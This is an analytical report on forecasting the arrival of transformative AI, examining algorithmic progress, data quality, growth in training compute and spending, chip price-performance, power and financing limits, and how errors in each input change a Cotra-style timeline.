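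The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest experiments used about 1e18 FLOP, and the largest LSTM runs used less than 1e17, so the original estimate extrapolates five or six orders of magnitude beyond the data. The first version's two measurements imply that the gain grows roughly as compute to the power 0.42. If the true exponent were 0.32, the gain at 1e23 FLOP would be about 4.5 times smaller. Researchers have also put far less work into scaling LSTMs than transformers, and tuning LSTMs better might narrow the gap. However, the revised version reports that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the scaling exponents is 25% larger or smaller.

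If the result holds, a rate of progress means little without a stated baseline algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical field that adopted transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except scale. The usual method would still have recorded algorithmic progress every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that modern transformers improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

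This matters for Cotra's forecast because her baseline is 2020, when GPT-3 was already a transformer. Applying the historical threefold annual rate to her compute requirement may therefore count the switch to transformers twice. The other large change, the Chinchilla correction, came after 2020, but its one-off factor of 3.7 equals little more than a year of progress at that rate.

Whether compute keeps growing also matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only while there is enough training compute to use them.

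But the switch to transformers can't explain the fast estimates for 2023 to 2025, since the leading language models in both years were transformers. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities rose in the year before its review without much growth in training compute. Better data is a more likely cause of that rise than scale.

### Better data

Measurements of algorithmic progress usually include everything that compute doesn't explain, and Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of this remainder comes from better data. Qwen3 is far more capable than Llama 2, though their designs are nearly the same. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge quantities of synthetic data (text that other models generate), much of it mathematics, code and questions like those on benchmarks. Developers also buy data made by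 human experts from Scale AI and Surge AI, which each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge bases the argument about data on experience rather than measurement, and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar experiment. They trained combinations of public model designs and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, with up to 1e19 FLOP, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Training on the newest data took 12 times less compute than training on the oldest to reach the same score, while using the newest design took 3.7 times less. Changing both together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, well below the 44 expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

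The overall rate is close to the one Hernandez and Brown found for images and well below 3. Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate may be too low, including that some improvements help only at large scale and that they didn't test synthetic data or work commissioned from experts. But the share they attribute to data may be too high for the largest models. Data quality matters more for small models, which have limited capacity, than for large ones, which can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm.

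Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of only about 3 to better data. They probably disagree with Patel and Han partly because they measure how well a model predicts text, while Patel and Han measure how well it answers questions. Training on text selected for being educational should help much more with answering questions than with predicting text. Whether that counts as progress towards transformative AI depends on how far the skill extends beyond the tests. Millidge compares such training to coaching a child for an exam, and takes the need for so much coaching as a reason to expect general AI somewhat later.

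Distillation, which is training a small model to imitate a larger one, produces even bigger savings. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT model with 3% of the training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Synthetic data written by a large model can likewise leave that model's compute uncounted. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate, but including them only lowers the rate from about 6 to 5. Developers often don't disclose which models they have distilled, so neither figure shows how much of the gain depends on compute spent on larger models.

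The sceptical LessWrong post provides a rough check on the overall rate of progress. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and in 2026 a program called nanochat matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to running the hardware more efficiently. This split is a guess by someone who claims no expertise in training language models, but the total is informative. Excluding cheaper hardware leaves a 100-fold improvement, or a factor of 1.9 a year. GPT-2 was small by today's standards, so this rate also fits the idea that gains are smaller at small scales.

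The same post criticises a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei that algorithmic progress had reached about 4 times a year. Some of that figure may be double counting. When a new chip can do faster, less precise arithmetic, engineers have to adapt their training software to use it. A laboratory may attribute the resulting saving to better software, while an outsider attributes it to a chip that performs more FLOP per dollar. A forecast that multiplies algorithmic progress by price-performance would then count the saving twice.

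Falling prices for running models seem to support a rate of about 3, though the agreement may be a coincidence. The price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, but much of that reflects cheaper chips, competition and smaller models trained for longer. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the part due to algorithms is close to the rate for training. But the LessWrong post attributes most of the saving in running costs to distillation, which would make the saving evidence about how cheaply developers can copy a capability.

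### Post-training

Most of these estimates describe pre-training, the phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Much of the recent improvement came from post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning described in the previous section. Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded post-training. The later studies use benchmark scores from finished models, so they capture some of its benefits, but they mostly lack figures for the compute it used. Scher assumed that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most of the models in the sample. A model that used more than assumed will look more efficient than it is.

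The few available estimates don't establish a trend. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from about ten times the training compute. Individual post-training techniques have usually had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. Anthropic has informally estimated a threefold gain each year, without giving its reasoning.

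A reasoning model also does more computation each time someone uses it, which offsets part of the computation saved in training. A tenfold gain from one invention doesn't show that another will follow next year. Post-training is the best argument for a rate above 3, but nobody outside the labs has the data to estimate how far above.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's title refers to "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has reached it. Frontier progress is how much improvements in algorithms and data help a developer reach a capability that no model has yet. A timeline estimate should use the frontier rate, because the first transformative model will have no earlier one to learn from.

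The two rates can be very different. Distillation and synthetic data greatly reduce the compute needed to match an existing model, but they do less to extend what the largest training runs can achieve. If the largest training run so far used 1e25 FLOP, distilling the resulting model won't produce a better one for the same compute. Developers who are catching up also know that the goal is achievable, and often roughly how to achieve it. Scher's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year is therefore useful for predicting how soon other developers could reproduce transformative AI, but is of little use for predicting when the first developer will build it. Scher also mentions an opposing argument that extra compute may bring diminishing returns at the frontier, making better algorithms more valuable there.

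Progress at the frontier is harder to measure. To know how much compute the algorithms of 2026 save on the hardest tasks, researchers would have to train a model with 2020 algorithms and enough compute to match today's best, which nobody has done. Instead, they usually train small models with the old methods and extrapolate, but this is unreliable when the savings from better algorithms change with scale.

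The limited indirect evidence points to a slower rate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) splits the best models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, into the effects of scale, progress shared across the industry and each company's own methods. The share due to scale rose from 77% to 88% over the study period, as the training compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold. Over the same period, the minimum compute needed to reach a given score fell rapidly. We would expect this pattern if catching up to the frontier is fast but advancing it depends mainly on spending.

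*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six tasks, the best score for a given amount of pre-training compute was so stable that older models predicted it well for newer ones. In mathematical reasoning, the best score kept rising for the same amount of compute. Knowledge exams may depend more on model size than tests of other skills do, so neither study rules out fast frontier progress in the areas where developers now use the most reinforcement learning.

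For a forecast like Cotra's, an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year seems more defensible than Ho's 10 times, which draws partly on catch-up estimates. Patel and Han's 1.57 is probably too low, since it leaves out post-training, synthetic data and large scale. Cotra's own rate of 1.3 to 1.4 is lower still, and would have cut the compute requirement by a factor of 4 to 8 between 2020 and 2026. Over the same period, a rate of 2 would have cut it by a factor of 64, and a rate of 5 by a factor of about 16,000.

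## How much computation will developers be able to buy?

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model, but the forecast also depends on how much compute a developer can buy. In Cotra's model, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and the largest training budget doubles every two, so the largest affordable training run grows by a factor of about 1.9 each year from 2025. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 *Trends in AI* dashboard, the compute used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of about 5 each year since 2020.

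Cotra expected fast growth up to 2025, and her budget forecast for that year was about right. It is harder to say how long training compute can keep growing fivefold each year, because some of the causes of that growth can't continue for long.

### Budget, price and time

If a developer buys its chips, the compute for a training run is a product:

training compute = dollars spent on hardware × FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × seconds of training

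The compute used in a training run is the product of hardware spending, price-performance, run length and utilisation, which is the share of the hardware's peak speed that the run achieves. Their growth rates therefore multiply too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that spending on hardware for the largest run grows about 3 times a year. In an analysis of run length, Epoch AI uses yearly growth of 1.35 times for price-performance and 1.4 times for run length. If utilisation stays the same, compute grows about 5.7 times a year, a little above the measured 5.

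A developer that rents chips pays by the hour, so a longer run already shows up in the bill:

training compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar

The dashboard shows training costs growing 3.5 times a year and performance per dollar growing 1.49 times. Together these imply that the computation bought for training grows about 5.2 times a year. Cotra's willingness to spend also covers the cost of a whole training run, so multiplying its growth by the growth in run length would count the extra time twice.

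| Way of counting | Spending | Price-performance | Run length | Yearly growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware bought | 3 | 1.35 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Cost of the run | 3.5 | 1.49 | included in spending | 5.2 |
| Cotra, from 2025 | 1.41 | 1.32 | included in spending | 1.9 |

Most of the difference from Cotra comes from spending. Her price-performance figure is only slightly lower than the recent ones.

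Lower estimates of growth in training compute may leave out the increasing length of training runs. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training compute grew about 4 times a year over the past decade, based on yearly growth of 1.5 times in hardware and 2.5 times in investment. Multiplying those two factors by 1.4 for longer runs would give about 5.3 times a year.

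The check from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) fits less well. The paper finds that the leading machines became 2.5 times faster each year, because they had 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Running such machines 1.4 times longer each year would increase the computation per run by a factor of only about 3.5. Developers may have made up the difference by using more of a machine, or several machines, for one run. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so it may also have missed some of the relevant machines.

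### What a dollar buys

Under Cotra's assumption, a dollar buys 32% more computation each year. She also capped this amount at a million times the 2020 level, but reaching the cap at that pace would take 50 years, so it has little effect on a forecast with a median around 2050. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

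That average combines growth in performance per dollar of only 6% a year until mid-2024 with growth of roughly 100% a year afterwards, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the previous generation. Three years with only one change of chip generation is not much evidence for a trend, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 chip, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold improvement in performance per dollar over nine years, also about 49% a year.

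Epoch AI measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit, can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives its speed on 8-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion. The bit-based measure counts these two speeds as the same performance, but a developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 gets twice as many FLOP for the same money. Growth in FLOP per dollar can therefore exceed 49% while developers are switching to numbers with fewer bits, though they can't keep halving the number of bits for long.

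These are also peak speeds, which real training runs don't reach. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and at most 20% for reinforcement learning when estimating training costs at two Chinese companies. A developer that moves more of its budget into reinforcement learning will therefore get fewer FLOP per dollar from the same chips.

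Their other assumption is a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a chip with the H100's peak speed. In the middle of both ranges, with 25% utilisation and a price of $2.25, a dollar buys

9.89e14 FLOP/s × 0.25 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 2.25 ≈ 4e17 FLOP

This is almost exactly what Cotra's trend predicts for 2025. The match is partly luck, since the ends of the two ranges give values from 1.8e17 to 8.3e17. But it suggests her price estimate was not a large source of error.

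The estimate depends on whether developers buy chips or rent them. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, or about 50 cents an hour when spread over the six years Google expects its servers to last. Renting one costs three to six times as much because the rental price also has to cover the rest of the server, the building, electricity, idle time and the owner's profit.

The price also depends on who is buying. Google designs its own chips and pays manufacturers to make them, while most other developers buy from Nvidia, whose margin is much larger. By Epoch AI's figures, one of Google's chips delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. Outside customers would get less performance per dollar than Google does, because Google adds its own margin when it rents the chips out.

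Rental prices can rise while chips improve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that by May the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year, because demand had outgrown supply. A forecast based on chip specifications would not capture this increase. Still, the combined range of plausible rental prices and utilisation spans a factor of about five, which equals only one year of recent growth in training compute.

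### The budget for one run

Cotra's $1 billion budget for 2025 was a bold assumption in 2020, about 1,000 times what AlphaStar had cost, but it turned out to be close. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5e26 FLOP. At the rental prices and utilisation above, this would have cost between $600 million and $2.8 billion. The true cost was probably in the lower half of that range, because Denain and Wu chose low utilisation for chips with slower connections than those sold in the United States.

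Her forecast and the recent trend differ much more after 2025.

| Year | Largest budget, Cotra | Largest budget, growing 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2026 | $1.4 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 2027 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| 2028 | $2.8 billion | $43 billion |
| 2029 | $4 billion | $150 billion |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $525 billion |

Cotra's spending cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP is now a little over $300 billion. If spending grows 3.5-fold each year, developers would reach the cap in 2029 or 2030 instead of the early 2040s, which is soon enough to affect forecasts for the next few years.

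### A final run is a small part of the cost

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, is only part of the cost of developing that model. Before that run, the company also uses compute for small experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with each company's total spending on compute for research and development.

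| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The totals for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax come from documents they published when they listed on the stock exchange. The shares are less certain, since Denain and Wu had to estimate what each run cost. About 40% of MiniMax's training compute went on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to leave chips idle for longer.

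"Spending on training" can therefore mean two amounts that differ by a factor of up to ten. Cotra's budget covers a single run, so it would look far too low next to a company's total compute bill. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of the company's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference (running models for users). If that split still holds and final runs still take a tenth of the research share, OpenAI will spend about $2.5 billion on all its final runs in 2026. That is between the two columns of the budget table, closer to the faster trend.

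The same proportions make Cotra's cap look high. A $300 billion final run would imply $3 trillion of research compute and $6 trillion of compute in total, or nearly a fifth of the American economy. A developer that expected a model to transform the economy might put half of its research compute into one run instead of a tenth. That would be a one-time fivefold increase in training compute, equivalent to one more year of growth at the recent rate.

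### Has any run been larger than Grok 4's?

Epoch AI's summary of its main findings, from around September 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The summary may be out of date. It also lists an Amazon site used by Anthropic as the largest AI data centre, but the November dashboard includes one twice as large. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 4e27 FLOP by November 2026, eight times the known record.

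OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably did exceed it. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying that the training run was OpenAI's first on more than 100,000 chips. Each Blackwell chip can do about 2.5e15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 of them would match Grok 4's total in a little over two months and reach 7e26 FLOP in three. With 8-bit numbers, they would reach about 1.4e27 FLOP in three months. These are rough estimates because OpenAI hasn't published the run's length or total compute.

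Even 1.4e27 is well below the trend. One plausible reason is that developers increased the size of their largest runs more slowly while they improved post-training, which was cheaper to scale up at first. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and expected GPT-6 to reverse this. Another plausible reason is that somebody trained a larger model without disclosing it.

The data are poor enough that either explanation could be right. Anthropic doesn't publish its training compute, so Epoch AI infers the figures for some Claude models from benchmark scores, and marks its estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. But it's impossible to tell from a score whether a model improved because of more compute or better algorithms. So the claim that training compute grows 5 times a year is well supported up to early 2025, but much less certain since then.

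Lack of hardware doesn't explain the gap. The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 35% utilisation it could repeat Grok 4's training run in 11 days, and in three months it could perform the 4e27 FLOP that the trend predicts. But a run that large would need the whole site for those three months, and xAI has rented part of it to Anthropic.

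### Training compute is growing faster than chip supply

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it grew much faster in 2023, at roughly 6-fold a year, after ChatGPT set off a rush to buy chips. Growth may have slowed again recently, but the change isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

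If the largest training run grows 5 times a year and supply grows 2.5 times, the run's share of the world's computing power doubles every year. That can't continue forever, but it could continue for years because the share is still small. At the end of 2025, about 16 million H100s' worth of AI chips were in operation. At 35% utilisation they could perform about 1.7e29 FLOP in a year, and Grok 4's training run used 0.3% of that. At one doubling a year, the share would take more than eight years to grow from 0.3% to 100%.

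In practice the limit would come sooner. Suppose one developer controls a quarter of the world's AI compute, uses half of it for research, and spends a quarter of its research compute on one final run. That run would take about 3% of the world's capacity, ten times Grok 4's share. If the share doubled every year, a developer would reach 3% in a little over three years, around the end of 2028.

Leading developers have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's total because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers probably used less than half. The rest runs things like recommendation systems, image generators and smaller companies' models. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers with a combined 20% share quadruple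 their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

### Physical limits and run length

These limits take effect at different times, and some are easier to get around than others.

| Limit | Current estimate | When it starts to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from existing businesses | The largest data-centre builders' capital spending grows 70% a year, their operating cash flow 23% | 2026 |
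| Length of a run | Runs longer than about nine months waste compute | 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029 |
| Leading developers' share of the world's chips | Doubles in about two and a half years | 2028 to 2031 |
| Electricity and chip factories | Growth in spending on the largest cluster slows to 20% or 30% a year | After 2030 |

The limit on run length comes from the cost of starting early. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can begin at once with today's chips and algorithms, or wait and train for less time with better ones. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *T* that ends on a fixed date provides effective compute proportional to

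T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and hardware by a factor of 1.35, so *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.4, and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and at that rate would reach this length around May 2027.

The length of the longest worthwhile run depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is very uncertain. If progress is tenfold a year, the limit is only 4.6 months, and developers may already have reached it. If progress is twofold a year, the limit is about a year. Faster algorithmic progress therefore has a small drawback that forecasts usually ignore, since it gives developers a reason to use shorter runs.

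Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in the computation they use falls from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, unless developers make up the difference with more chips. They could do this by building larger clusters or by spreading one run over several sites.

According to the dashboard, a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the electricity used by a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Money that a developer commits in late 2026 will therefore mostly buy capacity for late 2028. This makes forecasts for the next two years easier, because the largest sites are already under construction. In the dashboard's forecast, Meta's Hyperion site will have the power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, 2.5 times the size of Colossus 2 about 14 months earlier. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected faster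 growth, from more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month at the largest site in December 2025 to more than 225 by the end of 2027. Even that is only 3.4 times a year, so training compute can grow 5 times a year only if developers use more of each site for a single run, train for longer or connect several sites.

Planned sites can also be late. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its capital spending forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies had delayed delivering capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that the company had "demand that exceeds supply".

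Electricity is likely to be a bigger constraint by the end of the decade. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, by about 17 times in those two years, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. The company's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12, its electricity use will have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2025, compared with 3 times a year in the previous two years.

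By a rough calculation, the largest run in mid-2030, five years after Grok 4, would take about 1.6e30 FLOP if the 5-times trend continued. Completing it in nine months at 35% utilisation with 16-bit numbers would require the equivalent of nearly 200 million H100s. If computing power per gigawatt keeps improving as it has at OpenAI, the run would need about 60 gigawatts, or 30 with 8-bit numbers. That is several times what OpenAI hopes to have in total by the end of 2027.

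Epoch AI ran into the same problem when it prepared its 2025 projections. Extending the trend in spending implied so much demand for electricity in 2030 that Epoch lowered its two higher scenarios. In the published versions, the hardware for the largest cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion if progress disappoints investors, $200 billion if recent trends continue and $1 trillion if investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy. Even in the highest scenario, power constraints slow growth to 30% a year after 2030.

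### Can revenue and borrowing keep up?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from companies that have been building data centres very quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects those companies' forecasts of their 2026 capital spending.

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175 to $185 billion | $195 to $205 billion |
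| Meta | $115 to $135 billion | $135 to $145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720 to $740 billion |

The Microsoft figure for January is Fitzgerald's estimate. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Amazon and Google both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also projects more than $1 trillion for that year. Such forecasts have tended to be too low. Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

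The companies used to pay for this out of their profits, but that is becoming impossible. Epoch AI extrapolated capital spending and operating cash flow for five companies, including Oracle, and found that spending would exceed cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026. The results for that quarter came close to this prediction. Fitzgerald calculates that free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. For those three and Microsoft combined, it was $62 billion over the previous year, down 70% from a year earlier. Investors have started to object to the cost. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day after reporting its results, though slow growth in its search business also contributed.

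A company that runs out of free cash flow can still borrow or sell shares, and all five companies were still profitable. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that lenders won't be the main constraint in the near term, using Anthropic as a test. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of infrastructure when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, companies building for it had raised nearly $50 billion of debt. About $35 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. The other $15 billion pays for five data centres.

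The loan terms suggest that investors were cautious. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that promise, but charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the debt Broadcom backed. Google gave similar support for the data centres.

This is good evidence that a developer can borrow far more than its revenue would normally allow if a richer company guarantees the loans. But the guarantors also earn money from AI, so if demand fell sharply, Anthropic might miss its payments just as the chips lost their resale value and Broadcom and Google became less able to cover the losses. In the third quarter of 2026, Google already had negative free cash flow and $924 billion of future purchase commitments. The arrangement could finance several more years of growth,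 but it would make a downturn worse.

The best argument that growth will continue is that developers' revenue is growing about as fast as their costs. Training costs grow by a factor of about 3.5 each year. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Their combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

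Anthropic's revenue had reportedly reached a rate of $65 billion a year by the end of July. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $40 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, was running at just over $40 billion a year, less than the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026. The revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its own share.

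Developers don't spend all their revenue on training compute, however, because they also need chips to serve customers. The supply of tokens that the world's chips can generate is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that demand is growing about 10-fold. As chips become scarcer, developers give up more income by using them for training. OpenAI devoted a smaller share of its compute to research in 2025 than in 2024. If that trend continues, training compute will grow more slowly than total compute, even if revenue keeps tripling.

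You and Bye point out that if the two companies' revenue kept tripling each year, it would equal the size of the world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast. Either growth slows before then, or AI will have changed the economy enormously.

Capital spending leads to the same conclusion sooner. Once the leading developers have taken most of the world's chips, their compute can keep quadrupling each year only if the whole industry's does too. With chips' price-performance improving 49% a year, spending on new chips would have to multiply by about 2.7 each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and more than $7 trillion in 2029, or about a fifth of the American economy. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Transformative AI would do that by definition, so its revenue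 could remove the financial limit if it arrived before 2030. If it arrives later, training compute will probably have to grow much more slowly until then.

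## How many years does an error in each input shift the forecast?

A brain's speed, a horizon length and a chip's price are easier to compare once they are all expressed in years. The wait for transformative AI depends on how far effective compute still has to rise and how fast it is rising:

years to wait = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ yearly growth in orders of magnitude

The gap is the compute requirement divided by the effective compute of the largest training run so far, expressed as a power of ten. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap in Cotra's forecast at about 12 orders of magnitude. That is roughly the distance from GPT-3's training run, at 1e23 FLOP, to the medium-horizon median of 3e34. By the same account, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. The base-10 logarithms of those factors are 0.56 and 1.03, so the waits are

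12 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, the first wait ends in about 2042 and the second in about 2032.

Both growth rates are approximate. Cotra's three trends together give roughly 7-fold growth a year before 2025, when she expected budgets to rise quickly, and 2.5-fold afterwards, so 3.6-fold is a kind of average. Growth in her model slows again once spending reaches its ceiling, which is partly why her median was later than 2042. The 10.7-fold rate combines 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute with threefold algorithmic progress. It is near the low end of what the recent evidence supports, because 5-fold growth in training compute and 2- to 5-fold algorithmic progress would give a total of 10- to 25-fold a year.

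### Errors that add and errors that multiply

If the requirement is ten times higher than expected, the wait grows by 1.8 years at the slower rate and by 1.0 at the faster one. The extra time is the same whether the gap is 12 orders of magnitude or 3.

An error in the growth rate changes the wait proportionally, so it shifts longer forecasts by more years. Replacing growth of 3.6-fold a year with 10.7-fold shortens the wait by ten years if compute must grow by 12 orders of magnitude, and by five years if it must grow by 6. An error in the compute requirement alone would shift the forecast by ten years only if Cotra had overestimated the requirement by 5.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 300,000.

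The growth rate therefore matters less, relative to the requirement, as the gap closes. With four orders of magnitude left, switching between the two growth rates shifts the forecast by only about three years, while an error of one order of magnitude in the requirement still shifts it by as many years as it did at the start.

### The ranges in years

Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's speed span four orders of magnitude. Training compute scales with speed to the power of 1.8, so the range for training compute is 7.2 orders of magnitude. Moving from one end of that range to the other shifts the forecast by 13 or 7 years, depending on the growth rate.

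Horizon length multiplies training compute, so Cotra's full range, from one second to 1e9 seconds, spans nine orders of magnitude of compute. Going from one end to the other shifts the forecast by 16 years at the slower rate and 9 years at the faster one.

Varying one growth input while holding the others fixed requires a rate for each. The slower case can use Cotra's rate of about 1.32-fold a year for both algorithms and price-performance, which leaves 2.1-fold for spending. The faster case can use threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for price-performance, which leaves 2.6-fold for spending and longer training runs combined. If algorithms improved only 1.3-fold a year in the faster case, total growth would fall from 10.7-fold to 4.6-fold a year and the wait would be 18 years. If they improved tenfold a year, total growth would be 36-fold and the wait would be under 8 years.

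The table applies the same method to each input, using ranges from the sections on brain computation, model size, training, algorithms and spending. The results were calculated for this report and don't come from any forecaster's model. The last two columns give the difference in waiting time between the two ends of each range.

| Input | Range | Effect on the calculation | Years, 3.6-fold growth | Years, 10.7-fold growth |
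|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's speed | 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s | 7.2 orders of requirement | 13 | 7 |
| Horizon length | 1 to 1e9 seconds | 9 orders of requirement | 16 | 9 |
| Parameters at a given speed | 1e13 to 1e17 | 3.2 orders of requirement | 6 | 3 |
| Data needed | Cotra's formula or the Chinchilla rule | 1 order of requirement | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3- to 10-fold a year | Growth rate | 13 | 10 |
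| Spending | 1.41- to 3.5-fold a year | Growth rate | 15 | 5 |
| Price-performance | 1.22- to 1.66-fold a year | Growth rate | 5 | 1.5 |

Some of the ranges cover the plausible values better than others. Carlsmith thought the brain's speed might well lie outside his range, while few people would defend the top of the range for horizon length. Spending also couldn't keep growing at the top rate until the forecast date, because a budget growing 3.5-fold a year would reach Cotra's ceiling by about 2030.

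The table's figures for the brain's speed apply to only one neural network anchor. The other three anchors amplify errors in speed less or not at all. With Cotra's weights on the anchors, an error of one order of magnitude in the brain's speed moves the average requirement by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's range then corresponds to a shift in the forecast of 10 or 11 years at the slower rate and 6 years at the faster one.

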